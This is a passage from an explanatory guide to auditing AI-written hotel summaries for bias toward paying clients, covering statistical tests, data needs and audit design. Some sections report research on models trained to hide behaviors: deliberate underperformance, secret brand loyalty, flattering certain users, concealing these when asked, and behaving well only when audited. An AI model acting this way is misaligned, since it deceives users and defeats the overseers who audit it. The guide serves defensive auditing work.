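An auditor can also use repeated runs to detect edits by staff. If the auditor generates 19 new summaries of a hotel from the original inputs, an unedited published summary should be the most favorable of the 20 about 5% of the time. If the published summary is the most favorable for 30 of 100 clients but only 5 of 100 other hotels, someone has probably edited the clients' summaries or chosen them from several drafts.

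### Testing many things at once

An auditor who tests many measures, regions and types of hotel will find some differences by chance. Basu and Chakraborty ran 330 tests, so at a 5% false-alarm rate, about 16 would have appeared significant even if the swaps had no effect. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant.

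The auditor sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. The auditor then finds the last one in the list that satisfies

p_i ≤ (i / K) × q,

where i is its position and q is the acceptable share of false alarms, and reports that result and all those above it. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.04 and five above 0.05. Without a correction, five results would count as significant. With q = 0.05, the first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so only the first three pass.

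The correction works only if the auditor counts every test, including the abandoned ones. Dehkordi and colleagues logged every variant they tried. They also wrote their analysis plan in advance and froze it with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. They then looked at the test data only once.

In a later exploratory analysis, they looked for conditions under which a model's reading of the news predicted share prices after the market opened. Eight of 75 combinations of model and condition looked promising in two earlier quarters. On the later test data, five of the eight had effects in the opposite direction, and the other three had small effects.

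### Which test detects which kind of favoritism

Each test misses some of the ways in which a client's payments can change a summary.

| How the favoritism arises | Masked rerun | Before and after a contract | Guest outcomes | Independent summarizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt favors clients by name or badge | Yes | Yes | If the effect is large | Yes |
| Clients get a kinder selection of reviews | Not if the rerun uses the same selection | Yes, if measured against all reviews | If the effect is large | Yes, if it gets all reviews |
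| Training made the model favor a client | Yes, unless it recognizes the client | Only if the training followed the contract | If the effect is large | Yes, if it uses an unrelated model |
| Site keeps whichever version sells best | No | No, if every hotel benefits equally | No, if every hotel benefits equally | Shows kindness, not its cause |
| Site hides clients' negative summaries | No | Yes, if the auditor counts missing summaries | No | Yes, it can summarize the hidden hotels |
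| Staff soften clients' summaries | Only by comparing reruns with the published text | Yes | If the effect is large | Yes |

The masked rerun gives the clearest evidence of cause because only the identity changes, but it covers the fewest routes by which payment could affect a summary. If an age limit on reviews has already removed a client's complaints, the model will write the same flattering summary with or without the name. The auditor can avoid this problem by hiding the client's status before the system selects the reviews. The independent summarizer covers the most routes, but a gap between its summaries and the deployer's can have many causes. An auditor who can run only two tests should probably choose these.

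### Favoritism trained into a model

A deployer or its supplier could train a model to favor a client without putting an instruction in the prompt. Since 2025, researchers have planted such hidden tendencies in models to test whether auditors can find them.

Auditors have had mixed success at detecting hidden behavior in AI models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts two exercises from 2025. In one, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how people scored it. In the other, auditors who could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

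*AuditBench* is a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors. The researchers trained the models to display a behavior but not to admit it, and then had an AI agent investigate each one. The agent could make ten guesses, and an investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format, which users of an ordinary chat app can't do.

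Two of the behaviors resemble client bias. One group of models summarized information in ways that promoted the model itself, and the agent reliably found this through ordinary chat because it showed up in normal answers. Another group gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, but did much better with a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

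The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Average success across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, even with access to the model's internal activity.

A brand preference is harder to find if it appears only in conversations about the brand's products. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to prefer the soft drink Fanta, using text that never mentioned it. Petri, an automated auditor that wasn't told what to look for, found the preference in 33% of its sessions.

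The researchers then made the preference easier to detect. They attached a small trainable component to the original model and trained the component to imitate the suspect model's word probabilities. It was too small to copy everything, so it learned mainly the strongest consistent difference between the two models, which was the preference for Fanta. The combined model brought up Fanta even in unrelated conversations, and Petri now found the preference in every session. With a Qwen model, the same method raised detection only from 8% to 47%.

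This method requires the original model and the suspect model's full output probabilities, so it won't work through the ordinary API that customers use. The method could also miss a very weak preference. Talaei and colleagues planted the preference by having the model imitate a copy of itself instructed to favor Fanta, and they note that the method may work less well on preferences planted in other ways.

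An auditor who knows which brand to suspect has an easier task. In one version of the experiment, the suspect model named Fanta in 62% of its answers to questions about drink preferences, so asking about drinks would have exposed it. But *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that auditors who could only query a model seldom detected its hidden loyalty even when they knew whom it favored, and failed without that knowledge. Comparisons with similar names and checks of the training data helped more.

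LLM judges also detect manipulation more accurately when the prompt describes it. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, had models check answers for ten kinds of manipulation, including covert promotion of products. With a description in the prompt, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. Without one, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. A newer model, GPT-5.4, also tested without a description, wrongly flagged only 10% of clean answers but missed 27% of manipulative ones.

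Even the better figures are inadequate if biased summaries are rare. The share of flagged summaries that are truly biased is

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)),

where π is the share of all summaries that are biased, TPR is the share of biased summaries that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of clean ones it flags by mistake. Suppose 100 of 10,000 summaries are biased. A judge with GPT-4.1's better error rates would flag 88 of them along with 990 clean ones, for a precision of about 8%. An auditor should therefore not use such a judge to accuse individual hotels. Comparing average scores for clients and non-clients is more reliable, provided that the judge makes the same kinds of errors in both groups.

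### What an outsider needs

Readers are unlikely to detect bias toward paying businesses without an audit. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 17.9% of people using the chatbot that promoted sponsored books detected the bias, and 9.5% did when the promotion was subtler.

The following data would let an outsider run all four tests. Some of it has a public substitute.

| Data | What it is for | Public substitute |
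|---|---|---|
| List of clients and what each pays | Separating clients from other hotels | Partner and "Ad" badges |
| Start and end dates of contracts | Comparison before and after signing | Dates when badges appear or vanish on saved pages |
| All reviews, including those the filters removed | Tone gap, recall and the independent summarizer | Reviews still on the site |
| Old summaries, prompts and model versions | Reruns and signs of editing | Regularly saved copies of summaries |
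| Use of the live system | Masked rerun | A copy built from the published method |
| Refunds and complaints | Check against guest outcomes | Later reviews and complaints on other sites |

For outsiders working without the deployer's help, the independent summarizer is the easiest test to run, because the reviews are often public. They can also compare summaries from before and after a badge appears, but they have to start saving pages early because sites rarely show old summaries. Testing a copy of the system can show how the underlying model treats names, but not what the deployer's private settings do.

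Using badges or other proxies for payment makes a real effect look smaller. Suppose 20% of the hotels that an outsider labels as clients pay nothing, and 20% of those labeled as non-clients do pay. A true difference of 5 points would then appear as 3 points (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5). A study that relies on proxies and finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that a site is fair.

It helps to use several proxies, as Zhai and Ching did. They also ran a check on expensive products, and a comparable check here could test whether the difference disappears among clients that pay very little.

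Platforms have reasons to withhold some of this data, since contracts are confidential and reviews can identify guests. A platform could give an auditor coded hotel names and payment bands instead of contracts. The EU's data-access rules could also help researchers get data from very large platforms.

### Good behavior only under test

A deployer that knows when an audit is happening could suspend its favoritism until the audit ends, or give the auditor a test system whose prompt has no instructions to favor paying businesses. A model could also behave differently under test without the deployer's knowledge, if its training had tied the favoritism to something that appears only in live use, such as the wording of the production prompt.

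The auditor should therefore save live pages through ordinary accounts before announcing the audit, and keep doing so afterward. If the test system's summaries of clients are harsher than the live site's, but its summaries of other hotels match, the auditor probably hasn't tested the real system. It would also be suspicious if the difference in tone between summaries of clients and other hotels shrank when the audit began and grew back later.

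On the day it publishes a summary, the site could also publish a hash of the reviews, the prompt and the model version behind it. The auditor could later pick summaries at random and request the files. If anyone had changed them, the hash would no longer match. But a matching hash doesn't prove that those files produced the summary, so the auditor would still have to rerun the system and compare the result with what readers saw.
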